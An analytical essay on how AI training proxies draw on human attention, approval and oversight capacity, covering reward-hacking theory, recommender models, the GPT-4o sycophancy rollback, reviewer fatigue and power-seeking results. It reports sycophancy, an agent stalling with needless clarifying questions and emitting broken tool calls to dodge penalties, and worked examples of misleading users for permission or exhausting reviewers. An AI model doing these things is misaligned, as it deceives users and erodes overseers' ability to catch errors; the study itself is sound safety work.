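# Human attention, approval and oversight capacity as resources that learned proxies compete for

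## Proxies and the three human resources they draw on

Developers train AI systems on quantities they can measure, but they usually care about things that are harder to observe, such as whether a video was worth watching, whether advice was sound, or whether a program does what its owner needs. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, call the measurable stand-in a proxy. Many proxies are records of something a person did.

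Proxies learned for different tasks can draw on the same human resources, namely attention, approval and oversight capacity. A video ranker scores better if a person keeps watching, which takes their time. A chat assistant scores better if a person agrees that its answer is good, which should reflect a judgement. A coding agent writes software and runs commands on its own, and where its developers learn from users' reactions, it scores better if a person clicks "approve", which should follow a check. Good work tends to bring about these reactions, but so do cliffhangers, flattery and requests that arrive when the reviewer is tired.

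### How a proxy enters training

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that developers train a system to increase in place of what they want, such as watch time in place of enjoyment. The *training signal* is the feedback that changes the system during training, such as a viewer's click on a recommended clip. The *grader* is the person, model or program that scores the output. A paid rater who chooses the better of two answers is a grader. Because raters are slow and expensive, developers often use a collection of their choices to train a *reward model*, which predicts which answer people would prefer and can score answers that nobody has read. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) then trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to teach InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions. A *verifiable reward* is a training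 signal that a program computes, as when a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly training or search pushes a system towards higher values of its proxy. For example, choosing the best of a thousand drafts by reward-model score applies more pressure than choosing the best of two.

The distance between a proxy and its target has a simple notation. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write $r^*(x,y)$ for what developers actually want from an output $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the proxy. The proxy gap is

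$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y).$$

A gap alone does no harm. If the proxy undervalued every answer by the same amount, training would still favour the right ones. Misspecification, on their definition, begins where $\tilde r$ puts outputs in a different order from $r^*$, and reward hacking is what happens when training shifts a model towards outputs that raise $\tilde r$ while lowering $r^*$. In standard RLHF the developer maximises

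$$\mathbb{E}[r_\phi(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score and the second term penalises the trained model $\pi$ for moving away from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Lowering $\beta$ weakens the penalty and so raises the pressure.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) surveys earlier theory and experiments and finds they agree that the gap between a proxy and its target widens with optimization pressure, and that this gap is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends. For example, if clips that keep people awake score higher, training makes a ranker show more of them, even if the ranker has no goal of keeping anyone awake.

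### Attention, approval and oversight capacity

Attention is the limited time and mental effort that a person can give to content or to a decision, and attention given to one thing is not available for another. In a 1971 essay on organizations, quoted at length by the blog Conversable Economist (2015), the economist Herbert Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." He compared this to a world rich in rabbits, which is poor in lettuce because rabbits eat it. Information likewise consumes the attention of its recipients. Simon argued that recipients bear most of the cost of information, which for a newspaper includes the hours spent reading it. He also argued that a new computer or department reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it absorbs more information than it puts out. By that rule, a coding agent that reads a long error log and returns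 one correct line saves attention, while one that returns three thousand lines for review may use more attention than it saves.

Approval is a favourable judgement by a user, rater or reviewer that a system receives as feedback or as permission. Unlike attention, approval is not used up when given, so a rater who has approved one answer can still approve the next. But it can lose its value as evidence, because it informs a developer only as long as it depends on quality, and a system can win approval without deserving it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) recounts an experiment by Dario Amodei and colleagues in which human feedback was intended to teach a robotic claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to be holding the ball, and the supervisors rewarded it.

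The same thing happened on a much larger scale in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The update had made the model markedly more sycophantic, so that it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. In a small trial before launch, users seemed to like the new model, while some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update. Because several changes were made together, the episode does not isolate the thumbs data as the cause,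 but it does show user approval failing both as a training signal and as the evidence meant to catch a failure in training.

Oversight capacity is the rate at which reviewers can check AI output while still catching errors reliably. Somebody who clicks through five hundred requests in a day may have very little capacity in this sense. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) illustrates this with two guards, programs that decide which of a coding agent's actions to escalate, or send to a person for a decision. One guard escalates five actions a day and the other five hundred. The second can be less safe, although most people would expect the opposite. Its reviewer is in the habit of clicking "approve" by the three-hundredth routine request and lets through a dangerous action late in the queue, while the reviewer with five requests reads each of them. Turan simulates the tired reviewer instead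 of measuring one, but data from a real product agree at least in direction. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission prompts and that paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that having an overseer present does not make oversight reliable. They add that agents generate intermediate steps faster than a user can meaningfully review them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the resulting condition "oversight saturation", and warns that it compounds with the number of agents and can persist unnoticed for a long time before anything visibly fails. Simon described an older form of the problem, in which a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind during busy periods replaced them with faster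 printers, apparently without anyone asking whether the officials could read the extra dispatches. Caulfield reproduces the passage in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (2018).

Oversight capacity differs from attention because it depends on the evidence available to the reviewer as well as the reviewer's workload (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). A rested, attentive reviewer who sees only the agent's own summary can still miss a deleted file. Many deployed agent systems depend on this capacity. The same paper cites a study of 86 such systems by Pan and colleagues in which 74% relied primarily on human evaluation.

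### Means and ignored cost

A proxy can harm any of these resources by turning it into a means to a higher score. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give this idea an exact form. They draw a decision problem as a diagram in which arrows run from the system's decision $D$, through variables in the world, to its score $U$. For any variable $X$ they ask whether the expected score would change if the decision could act on $X$ alone and leave its other effects as they were. In symbols, there is an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

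$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D].$$

Here $U_{X_d}$ is the score when $X$ takes the value it would have had under some decision $d$, and $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what the system observes before it decides. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path $D \to X \to U$. In their example, a recommender chooses posts, the posts influence a user's opinions, and the opinions influence clicks. The path runs through the opinions, so a system that maximises clicks may gain from posts that stir strong emotions, if emotional users are easier to predict. The criterion establishes whether an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is.

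This definition excludes side effects. Even if every optimal policy changes $X$, the change is not a means to a higher score when no arrow leads from $X$ to the score. Side effects can still do harm, because an optimizer will deplete a resource that its score leaves out whenever doing so raises the score.

A developer who selects systems on accuracy alone can miss large differences in how much human review they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a measurement of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%, so the first required about a third more work from reviewers.

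Training can also push a system to take up people's time when the reward doesn't adequately account for it. The software company Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, partly on users' responses to its actions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. The rate of edits dropped steeply until Cursor changed the reward. Cursor treated this as a problem of too little editing, but every needless question also took a programmer's time, and the reward did not penalize that enough to stop the shift towards asking questions.

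A designer can put a price on the interruption. Cursor's autocomplete tool, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

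$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so it pays to interrupt only when $p$ exceeds 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted those it made at a 28% higher rate. Here a proxy made out of human approval reduced the demand on human attention. The price applies only to rejections, however. A faulty suggestion that a hurried programmer accepts still earns the full 0.75.

A proxy can harm one resource in both ways at once, and time on a video platform is the clearest case. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips without knowing whether the guest loved them or hopes somebody will take the bowl away. In the paper's model, the $t$-th item in a session gives the user's reflective self a net benefit of $I_t v_t - W$, where $v_t$ is the item's value,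 $I_t$ captures diminishing returns, and $W$ is what the user would have gained by leaving to do something else. If $I_t v_t$ is 0.4 for the next clip and $W$ is 1, the viewer loses 0.6 by staying, but session length, which is the platform's score, still goes up by one item. The viewer's time is a means, because more of it raises the score, and also an uncounted loss, because the score leaves out $W$. The model assumes a platform that wants only to make its users happy, so the result doesn't depend on greed.

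In *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026), Google engineers Chang, Montazer and colleagues describe a related difficulty with watch time on YouTube Shorts. They note that a long watch can reflect enjoyment or passive consumption, and that a short one can mean dislike, quick satisfaction or a search for something else. Watch time therefore measures how much attention viewers gave, but not what it was worth to them.

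### A claim about nearly every proxy

Ngo and colleagues consider convincing other agents to do what one wants a useful subgoal for almost any final goal. They also argue that human feedback rewards a model for appearing harmless and ethical, and that if supervisors reward answers because they hold false beliefs, training could give the model a goal of being as convincing as possible. They were writing about future systems far more capable than those of 2022, and they presented the argument as conjecture. A broader claim extends it to systems of every kind, holding that nearly every learned proxy rewards influence over human attention, approval or oversight capacity.

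A proxy rewards influence in the troublesome sense if, given two outputs of equal worth to the person, it scores one higher because that output keeps the person longer, wins agreement more easily or evades a check. Without the condition of equal worth, the claim that proxies reward influence is trivial, since an assistant that answers correctly also influences its user's approval, and nobody minds that.

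Some proxies look likely to fail that test. When a program in a sealed environment checks a proof, no human is involved between the system's decision and its score. Much of a coding agent's training resembles this, because developers rely mainly on simulated coding environments and, as Jackson and colleagues remark of Composer, the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Even the other exploit they found in live training bypassed people. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command), and Composer learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, thereby avoiding the negative reward. If most exploits turned out to target test suites and data pipelines in this way, the claim would apply only to systems that learn from human reactions.

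A proxy might also involve people and still order outputs correctly. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, for example, longer sessions do mean happier users if those users have no impulsive self. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a single number can perfectly represent the ordering a particular task needs, so compressing a rich objective into a score does not by itself prove that exploitation will follow. A path on a diagram may also never matter in practice if the pressure is too weak for training to find it, so measured behaviour has to count for more than the diagram. Wang and colleagues observe that early in training, a high proxy score tends to go with real quality.

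When a verifiable reward comes from a test suite whose results reviewers can't affect, an agent gains nothing by influencing them, which counts against the claim as worded. But the same suite gives full marks to a change that takes ten minutes to review and to one that takes a day, so it doesn't penalize the agent for using more of the reviewer's time. How much harm this does depends on whether using more of that time helps the agent pass the tests.

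## What happens to a resource the objective leaves out

A coding agent scored by tests that ignore reviewers' time has a reason to use up that time only if doing so helps raise its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved what happens to whatever a proxy leaves out, using a model in which everything people value draws on one limited pool of resources, so neglecting one thing always frees resources for another.

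### The swap argument

The model describes the world with $L$ attributes that a person values, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. For a video service, these might include clicks, variety and the well-being of its users. The person's utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. The designer gives the system a proxy $\tilde U$ that rises with $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$, and does not depend on the rest, the "unmentioned" attributes.

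Two limits apply. Feasible states satisfy $C(s) \le 0$, where the cost $C$ also rises with every attribute. Once the system has used all the available resources, it can therefore add to one attribute only by taking from another. Each attribute also has a floor $b_i$, the lowest value it can have. The authors assume nothing about the algorithm except that it moves through feasible states and eventually drives the proxy as high as the limits allow. By their Theorem 1, if this process settles on a state $s^*$, then

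$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every unmentioned attribute } k.$$

The proof trades an omitted attribute for a higher proxy score. Suppose a video feed has settled at its best proxy score while variety, which the proxy omits, is still above its minimum. Variety uses some of the viewer's attention, so reducing it slightly frees attention that the feed can use to get more clicks. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score, so the original score was not the best. The same argument applies to any omitted attribute that is still above its minimum. The ranker doesn't have to penalize variety or even represent it.

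Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* quotes an earlier, looser statement of the idea by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values." Under the shared constraint, a high value of an unmentioned attribute ties up resources, so the system drives that value to the low extreme.

A system can drive an attribute that its proxy omits to its minimum without making people worse off. In Neth's example, the feasible states satisfy $x + y \le 5$, true utility is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $y$. A person loses one unit of utility and gains two for each unit the system moves from $x$ to $y$, so a person choosing directly would also reduce $x$ to zero. To show harm, we need to know how much people lose as the omitted attributes fall.

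### A recommender with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the harm with a content recommender. Its designers care about ad revenue $A$, engagement quality $B$ (meaningful interactions, for example), content diversity $C$ and community well-being $D$. Total value is the sum $A + B + C + D$. The constraint stands for users' finite attention and the limited space on the screen:

$$A^2 + B^2 + C^2 + D^2 \le 100.$$

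The designers use $A + B$ as their proxy because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The service starts with a chronological or random ranking, which gives it plenty of diversity and well-being. The starting point and the floor of zero in the path below are illustrative.

| Stage | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | $D$ | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.78 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.6 |
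| Highest total value | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Total back at its starting level | 6.78 | 6.78 | 2 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but total value rises only until all four attributes equal 5, and then falls. Because the constraint adds up squares, a small gain in revenue at the start reduces diversity by only about 0.3 times as much. At the midpoint the gain and the loss are equal, and by the third row diversity loses 3.4 units for each unit of revenue gained. Most of the damage therefore comes late. Total value falls by 3.4 points while the proxy gains its last 0.6, and an engineer who watched only the proxy would see it still improving, but more slowly.

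Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the relevant quantity the sensitivity of an attribute,

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

which is roughly the value a person gains per unit of resource spent on it. In this example the sensitivity of an attribute with value $s_i$ is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 0.25 for revenue and 0.07 for diversity, so moving attention from diversity to revenue helps. Past the midpoint the order reverses, but the proxy still favours the move. Choosing two better metrics would not have saved the designers, because the authors find that optimizing any pair of the four eventually leaves total value below where it started.

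Neth suggests measuring such a loss against two baselines. The recommender's final state is 5.9 points worse than the best feasible state and 3.4 points worse than the starting state. The larger figure is also the most points it would be worth giving up to find out what people value and optimize that instead.

The fixed total of 100 is somewhat questionable, because a real service can get more attention by keeping people online longer. The model can represent this if the constraint covers a viewer's whole day and sleep becomes a fifth attribute. The proxy doesn't include sleep, so Theorem 1 applies to it too, and the optimum would leave viewers with as little sleep as the floor allows. The theorem then covers attention that a service takes from the rest of a person's life as well as attention it uses badly.

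### How far total value can fall

In the recommender example, the floors stop the fall at 14.1. Theorem 2 identifies when low enough floors would let total value sink below any level one cares to name. The condition is that for every utility level $u$, the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact, which in this setting means closed and bounded. In other words, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds if and only if, for any level $u$, any proxy that omits something and any unmentioned attribute, some floor for that attribute is low enough that optimization ends at $u$ or below. They also give a simpler condition that guarantees compactness. It requires mainly that each attribute's sensitivity shrink towards zero as the attribute grows, so that the thousandth unit of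 clicks is worth very little for what it costs.

Neth raises two objections to using this result as an argument against proxies. One is that the result describes what would happen if the floors were low, and they may not be. Neth's example has two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, with the constraint $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, floors of zero and a proxy that measures only happiness. Optimization ends near $(4.25, 0)$, where total value is about 4.25. Someone who started at $(3, 3)$ falls from 6 to 4.25, while someone who started at $(2, 2)$ gains slightly. Similarly, a badly run recommender that started at 2 on all four attributes, with a total of 8, would end at 14.1. Its users would be better off even though the service had abandoned diversity and well-being completely.

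The other objection is that compactness excludes any utility function with a worst possible value. Every feasible state is at least as good as that value, so the set in the condition extends downwards without limit. People whose losses are bounded can still lose a great deal to a bad proxy, so the condition misses cases it ought to cover.

The recommender's constraint contains a square, which grows again as values fall below zero, so the constraint behaves as the model requires only for values of zero or more. The recommender can therefore illustrate a decline, but not one without limit.

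Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, holds if, before optimization begins, some attribute the proxy leaves out is above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current one. When it holds, Theorem 1 implies that full optimization leaves people worse off than they were. The recommender example narrowly meets the condition. With diversity at zero, the highest possible total is 17.3, reached when the other three attributes are at 5.77 each, and the service started at 17.6. Actual Balance seems the better basis for worrying about human attention, approval and oversight capacity because it doesn't require unlimited disaster. It requires only that people now have a reasonable amount of something the proxy ignores, such as reviewers with enough time to read what they approve, and that no improvement elsewhere could make up for losing it entirely.

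### Partial neglect and wrong weights

The prediction that a system will completely neglect a resource its objective leaves out depends on assuming that the system responds only to its proxy. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In their version, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several kinds of quality, each with diminishing returns. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 measures how far the agent's behaviour follows the grader instead of the designer's real aims. If an ungraded quality $i$ has weight $w_i$ for the designer, the agent behaves as if its weight were only $(1-\lambda)w_i$.

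Suppose that two kinds of quality matter equally, each grows with the square root of effort, and the grader scores only one of them, at its correct weight. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent gives the ungraded quality 20% of its effort, where the ideal is 50%, and total quality falls by about 5%. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the ungraded share approaches zero and the outcome approaches Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. Most products are probably closer to the moderate case than to this extreme, but moderate misallocation is also easier to overlook.

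Wang and Huang also argue that the ungraded share of quality grows as agents gain tools. An agent can misuse each tool, and it can also combine any two badly. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 things to check and 20 tools give at least 210. Since evaluation budgets rarely grow that fast, they conclude that coverage shrinks towards zero. They reject the reply that one grader could score the whole result, because a single score supplies only one dimension of feedback. That seems too quick, because the designer's own objective in their model is a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and a grader that reported it accurately would create no distortion. The distortion comes from qualities that don't affect the score, and the number of scores matters less.

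A grader that counts everything people value can still weight it wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every attribute people value but trade them off at different rates than people do. Its restaurant agent has accurate data on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet some proxies that rise with both still favour serving as many meals as possible to thoroughly dissatisfied customers. In the recommender example, suppose the proxy counts all four attributes but gives revenue and engagement ten times the weight of the others. Optimization then ends near $(7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70)$, with a total of 15.5, still below the starting value. Adding a small penalty for reviewers' time to an agent's score could fail in the same way.

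How bad the result can be depends on the shape of the feasible region. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the region is bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to an outcome worth at most $\eta$ if and only if some state on the Pareto frontier is worth at most $\eta$. The Pareto frontier is the set of states from which one attribute can rise only if another falls. They stress that the proof shows only that harmful proxies exist, and that they have no estimate of how often training would produce one.

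### When influencing a variable helps the score

In all these models, a resource suffers because the score omits it or gives it too little weight. A resource can also suffer because the score depends on it. Everitt and colleagues' concept of an instrumental control incentive covers this case. In their example, the posts a recommender shows change users' opinions and therefore what they click.

To illustrate the definition with invented numbers, suppose provocative posts leave a viewer agitated, calm posts leave the viewer calm, and the chance of a click is as follows.

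| | Agitated viewer | Calm viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Provocative post | 60% | 40% |
| Calm post | 30% | 50% |

The recommender can get a 60% click rate by provoking viewers or 50% by keeping them calm, so it provokes them. If a viewer saw the provocative post in the state of mind that a calm post would have produced, the click rate would drop to 40%. The viewer's agitation therefore accounts for some of the clicks, which gives the recommender a control incentive on it.

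If everybody instead clicked on provocative posts 60% of the time and calm posts 50% of the time, the recommender would still choose provocation and the viewer would still end up agitated. But replacing the viewer's agitated state of mind with a calm one would leave the click rate at 60%, so agitation would be a side effect that the recommender influences without having an incentive to. A viewer would notice no difference between this case and the first, but a designer would notice one when scoring posts by the clicks they would get from the viewer's original self. That change would make the calm post win in the first case and would change nothing in the second.

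A control incentive can also work in people's favour. If the 60% in the table were 45%, the calm post would win with 50%. Since an agitated viewer would click on it only 30% of the time, the recommender would have an incentive to keep viewers calm.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) defines a control incentive as one that exists only when an agent can influence a variable and doing so is useful to it. In the paper's example, a lecturer who wants students to do well on a test must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision changes attendance, which changes test results, so the lecturer has a control incentive on attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no control incentive on it because they can't influence it. An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and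 colleagues, 2019), used the concept of an intervention incentive, which required only that control would be useful if the agent had it. Carey and colleagues point out that under this older definition, a chess program would always have an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about.

The graphical test checks only whether a path runs from the decision through the variable to the score, so it can come out positive even when the actual numbers produce no incentive. A negative result is more conclusive, because if no path runs from an agent's decision through a reviewer's approval to its score, no choice of numbers can create an incentive to control that approval. Carey and colleagues warn that even then, another variable may stand in for the missing one. A recommender with no incentive to control opinions but a strong incentive to control mood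 could choose much the same posts as one with an incentive to control opinions.

Side effects on people may matter enough to need a broader definition of incentive. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) deals with people whose preferences change as they interact with a system. It deliberately defines an incentive to influence to include some changes that Everitt and colleagues' definition would treat as accidental. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes control incentives from intention. Intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, whereas a control incentive depends on whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control. Finding a control incentive on a user's opinions therefore doesn't establish that a particular recommender changed them on purpose.

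### How much depends on the assumptions

Theorem 1 describes where optimization ends, but real training usually stops earlier. Neth notes that the theorem gives no information about how quickly optimization reaches that end point. In the recommender example, a team that stopped at the midpoint would have found the best feasible state despite using a flawed proxy. Training can also stall long before the end point. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy gradient methods, which make a model's high-scoring outputs more likely, and shows that a model can stall near an output with a middling proxy score and little real value. Stalling there protects people from the proxy's worst optimum but also keeps them from the best answer.

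*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which harm depends on competence. Under these conditions, a highly capable system pursuing a fixed objective over outcomes brings about catastrophe, random or simple behaviour is safe, and a system with the right limits on its capabilities is useful. In the paper's example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle even to write a change that anyone would accept.

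Limiting optimization helps less when the proxy is wrong about something the system already does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares two proxies for the same five possible outputs. One proxy overrates two outputs that are poor and initially rare. As optimization against it increases, the true reward rises to about 0.666 before falling to 0.398. The other proxy most overrates an output that is already common, and the true reward falls from the start. Even an optimizer confined to a limited set of policies reached a proxy score of 0.870 with a true reward of about 0.042. A chat model that already flattered its users often, and whose raters liked the flattery, would resemble the second case, so even light optimization would lower the true reward.

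The swap argument also depends on real trade-offs, so it fails to the extent that an omitted attribute helps produce a measured one. Suppose viewers tire of repetitive feeds, so that each unit of diversity adds half a unit to measured revenue. The recommender then ends at $(6.67, 6.67, 3.33, 0)$, with a total of 16.7. Some diversity survives because it raises revenue, but well-being still falls to zero. Wang and Huang reach the same conclusion for their model, in which links between graded and ungraded qualities reduce the neglect but don't eliminate it. The same probably applies to reviewers' time. Clear code tends to be easier to test as well as to read, so optimizing for passing tests encourages an agent to write code with some clarity, but not to add clarity that would help only the reviewer.

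The theorem assumes that more of a measured attribute always raises the score. If revenue and engagement quality each stopped adding to the score at 6, they would use 72 of the 100 units. The recommender would get the same score whether it used the remaining 28 on diversity and well-being, for a total of 19.5, or left both at zero, for a total of 12. A test suite with a pass mark also stops rewarding improvement past a threshold. Once the tests pass, taking more or less of a reviewer's time doesn't change the agent's score. Its behavior then depends on habits it acquired elsewhere, which the model doesn't predict.

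Everitt and colleagues' results cover a single decision, although choosing a whole policy at once can count as one. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) lists the restriction to one agent and one decision as a limit of earlier work. *MONA* (2025) applies the graphical test to each action in a longer task and finds that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward. This extension matters considerably for human oversight. If a reviewer approves or rejects an agent's work at step 200 and the decision counts towards the agent's score, the previous 199 steps may have affected what the reviewer has seen and how tired the reviewer is.

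A path on an incentive diagram affects an agent's behaviour only if the agent can find it. Carey and colleagues say that incentive analysis predicts behaviour by assuming an agent "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. A weak agent may never discover that long reports tire reviewers, even if tired reviewers would raise its score. Wang and Huang conjecture that an agent does better by putting all its effort into the work until its capability passes a threshold, after which it gains more by diverting some effort into making outputs harder to assess. They have only a partial proof. They also describe a drift that requires no strategy, in which more capable agents produce longer and more intricate work and a grader with fixed capacity assesses less of it.

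## How far the claim holds across different training signals

Some training signals consist of human reactions, and others involve no person at all. Testing the claim that nearly every learned proxy rewards influence over people requires finding where, if anywhere, a person comes between a system's output and its score.

### Where people enter

People's reactions can be the score itself or the data used to train the grader. A company can also use them to choose which finished model to release.

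| Training signal | Where human reactions enter | Resource most exposed | Can swaying a person raise the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and watch time | The score itself | Attention | Yes |
| Thumbs-up ratings | The score itself | Approval | Yes |
| RLHF reward model | The data behind the grader | Approval | Not directly, but imitating answers that swayed raters can |
| AI grader | The grader's own training and instructions | Approval | Not directly, but the grader may share people's weaknesses |
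| Unit tests | Usually only the choice of model to release | Oversight capacity | Only if the agent needs a person's permission while it works |
| Proof checker in a closed environment | Nowhere | None | No |

With clicks and watch time, the viewer's reaction is the measurement, so anything that changes the reaction changes the score. The period the score covers affects which kinds of influence raise it. A ranker scored on the next click gains from a misleading headline but not from turning an occasional viewer into a habitual one. If the score is total viewing over several months, the ranker gains from forming habits as well.

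Users usually judge an answer with a thumbs-up just after reading it, before they have acted on the advice. At that point, a wrong answer that is warm and confident can look just like a right one.

When RLHF uses a reward model, nobody reads most of the answers during training, so an answer can't affect its score by influencing a living rater. The model therefore has no control incentive on anyone's approval, but it does have an incentive to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. If raters tended to prefer the more flattering of equally accurate answers, the reward model will probably have learned to prefer flattery too, and the trained model will flatter users just as it would if it sought their approval. If the developers then collect new comparisons of the model's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them, each round of retraining lets the model's answers influence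 later scores through living raters again.

An AI grader is a model that scores outputs against written instructions. Its developers wrote those instructions and may have trained the grader partly on human preferences, so raters' preference for confident prose can pass to the grader and then to the next model. But some text that earns an undeserved high score from a grader would not fool a person. A system that learned to raise its score with strings of gibberish would have learned a bad proxy without learning anything about influencing people.

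Unit tests run a program's code and compare the results with the expected ones. A person wrote the tests, but the agent can't influence that person afterwards. People come back in if the agent has to ask permission while it works. To take invented numbers, suppose an agent's code passes 80% of the time if the user lets it install a certain package and 50% of the time otherwise. A plain request wins permission 60% of the time, and a request that plays down the risk wins it 90% of the time. The plain request leads to a pass rate of

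$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 68\%,$$

and the misleading one to 77%. Nobody's opinion is part of the score, yet misleading the user is worth nine points. Because most training of coding agents takes place in simulated environments, this path is probably absent from much of it. It would appear if developers trained on live sessions, or simulated the user as well as the computer.

The clearest exception to the claim is a proof checker, which accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. People still have to choose the statement to prove and make sure it means what they intended. After that, a proof that no reader could follow receives the same reward as an elegant one, so the system gains nothing by confusing people. However, the exception holds only if the system is confined to a closed environment. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner,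 2022) recounts a thought experiment by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in which a system turns the whole planet into computing hardware to prove a conjecture. That system could have the same proof checker, but it can also act on the outside world.

Whichever of these signals a model is trained on, the decision about which version to release can add selection for approval. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a coding agent on unit tests alone and ships the one that trial users like best. If the versions' appeal to users follows a normal distribution, the winner will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations more appealing than the typical version. This selection is weak compared with training, and weaker still if the ten versions behave almost identically. But it can let through approval-seeking behaviour that training has already produced, as happened when OpenAI launched its sycophantic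 GPT-4o update after a favourable user trial.

"Nearly every proxy" therefore overstates the case. The claim holds for signals that consist of human reactions and for graders that imitate them, but not for scores that a program computes in a sealed environment. It is closer to true of whole products, because developers often combine several signals. For example, a model trained on mathematics with a proof checker may also have been trained with human raters on how to talk to users.

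### Means that serve many goals

A more general argument might extend the claim to the exceptions. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue whatever would help them achieve almost any goal in a wide range of situations. Survival is an example, since an agent can do more for most goals if it still exists next year. Bostrom prefers not to call such goals "drives", and points out that filing a tax return is useful for many human purposes although nobody has a drive to do it. Similarly, a coding agent may need a reviewer's approval to fix a bug, move a database or upgrade a library, whether or not its training ever rewarded approval.

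Bostrom offers convergence as a way to predict an agent's behaviour when we know little about its final goals. If competent designers have given an agent a particular goal, we can instead predict that it will pursue that goal.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a mathematical version of part of the thesis. They model the world as a finite set of states, with actions that move the agent between them and a reward for being in each state. They define the power of a state $s$ as

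$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

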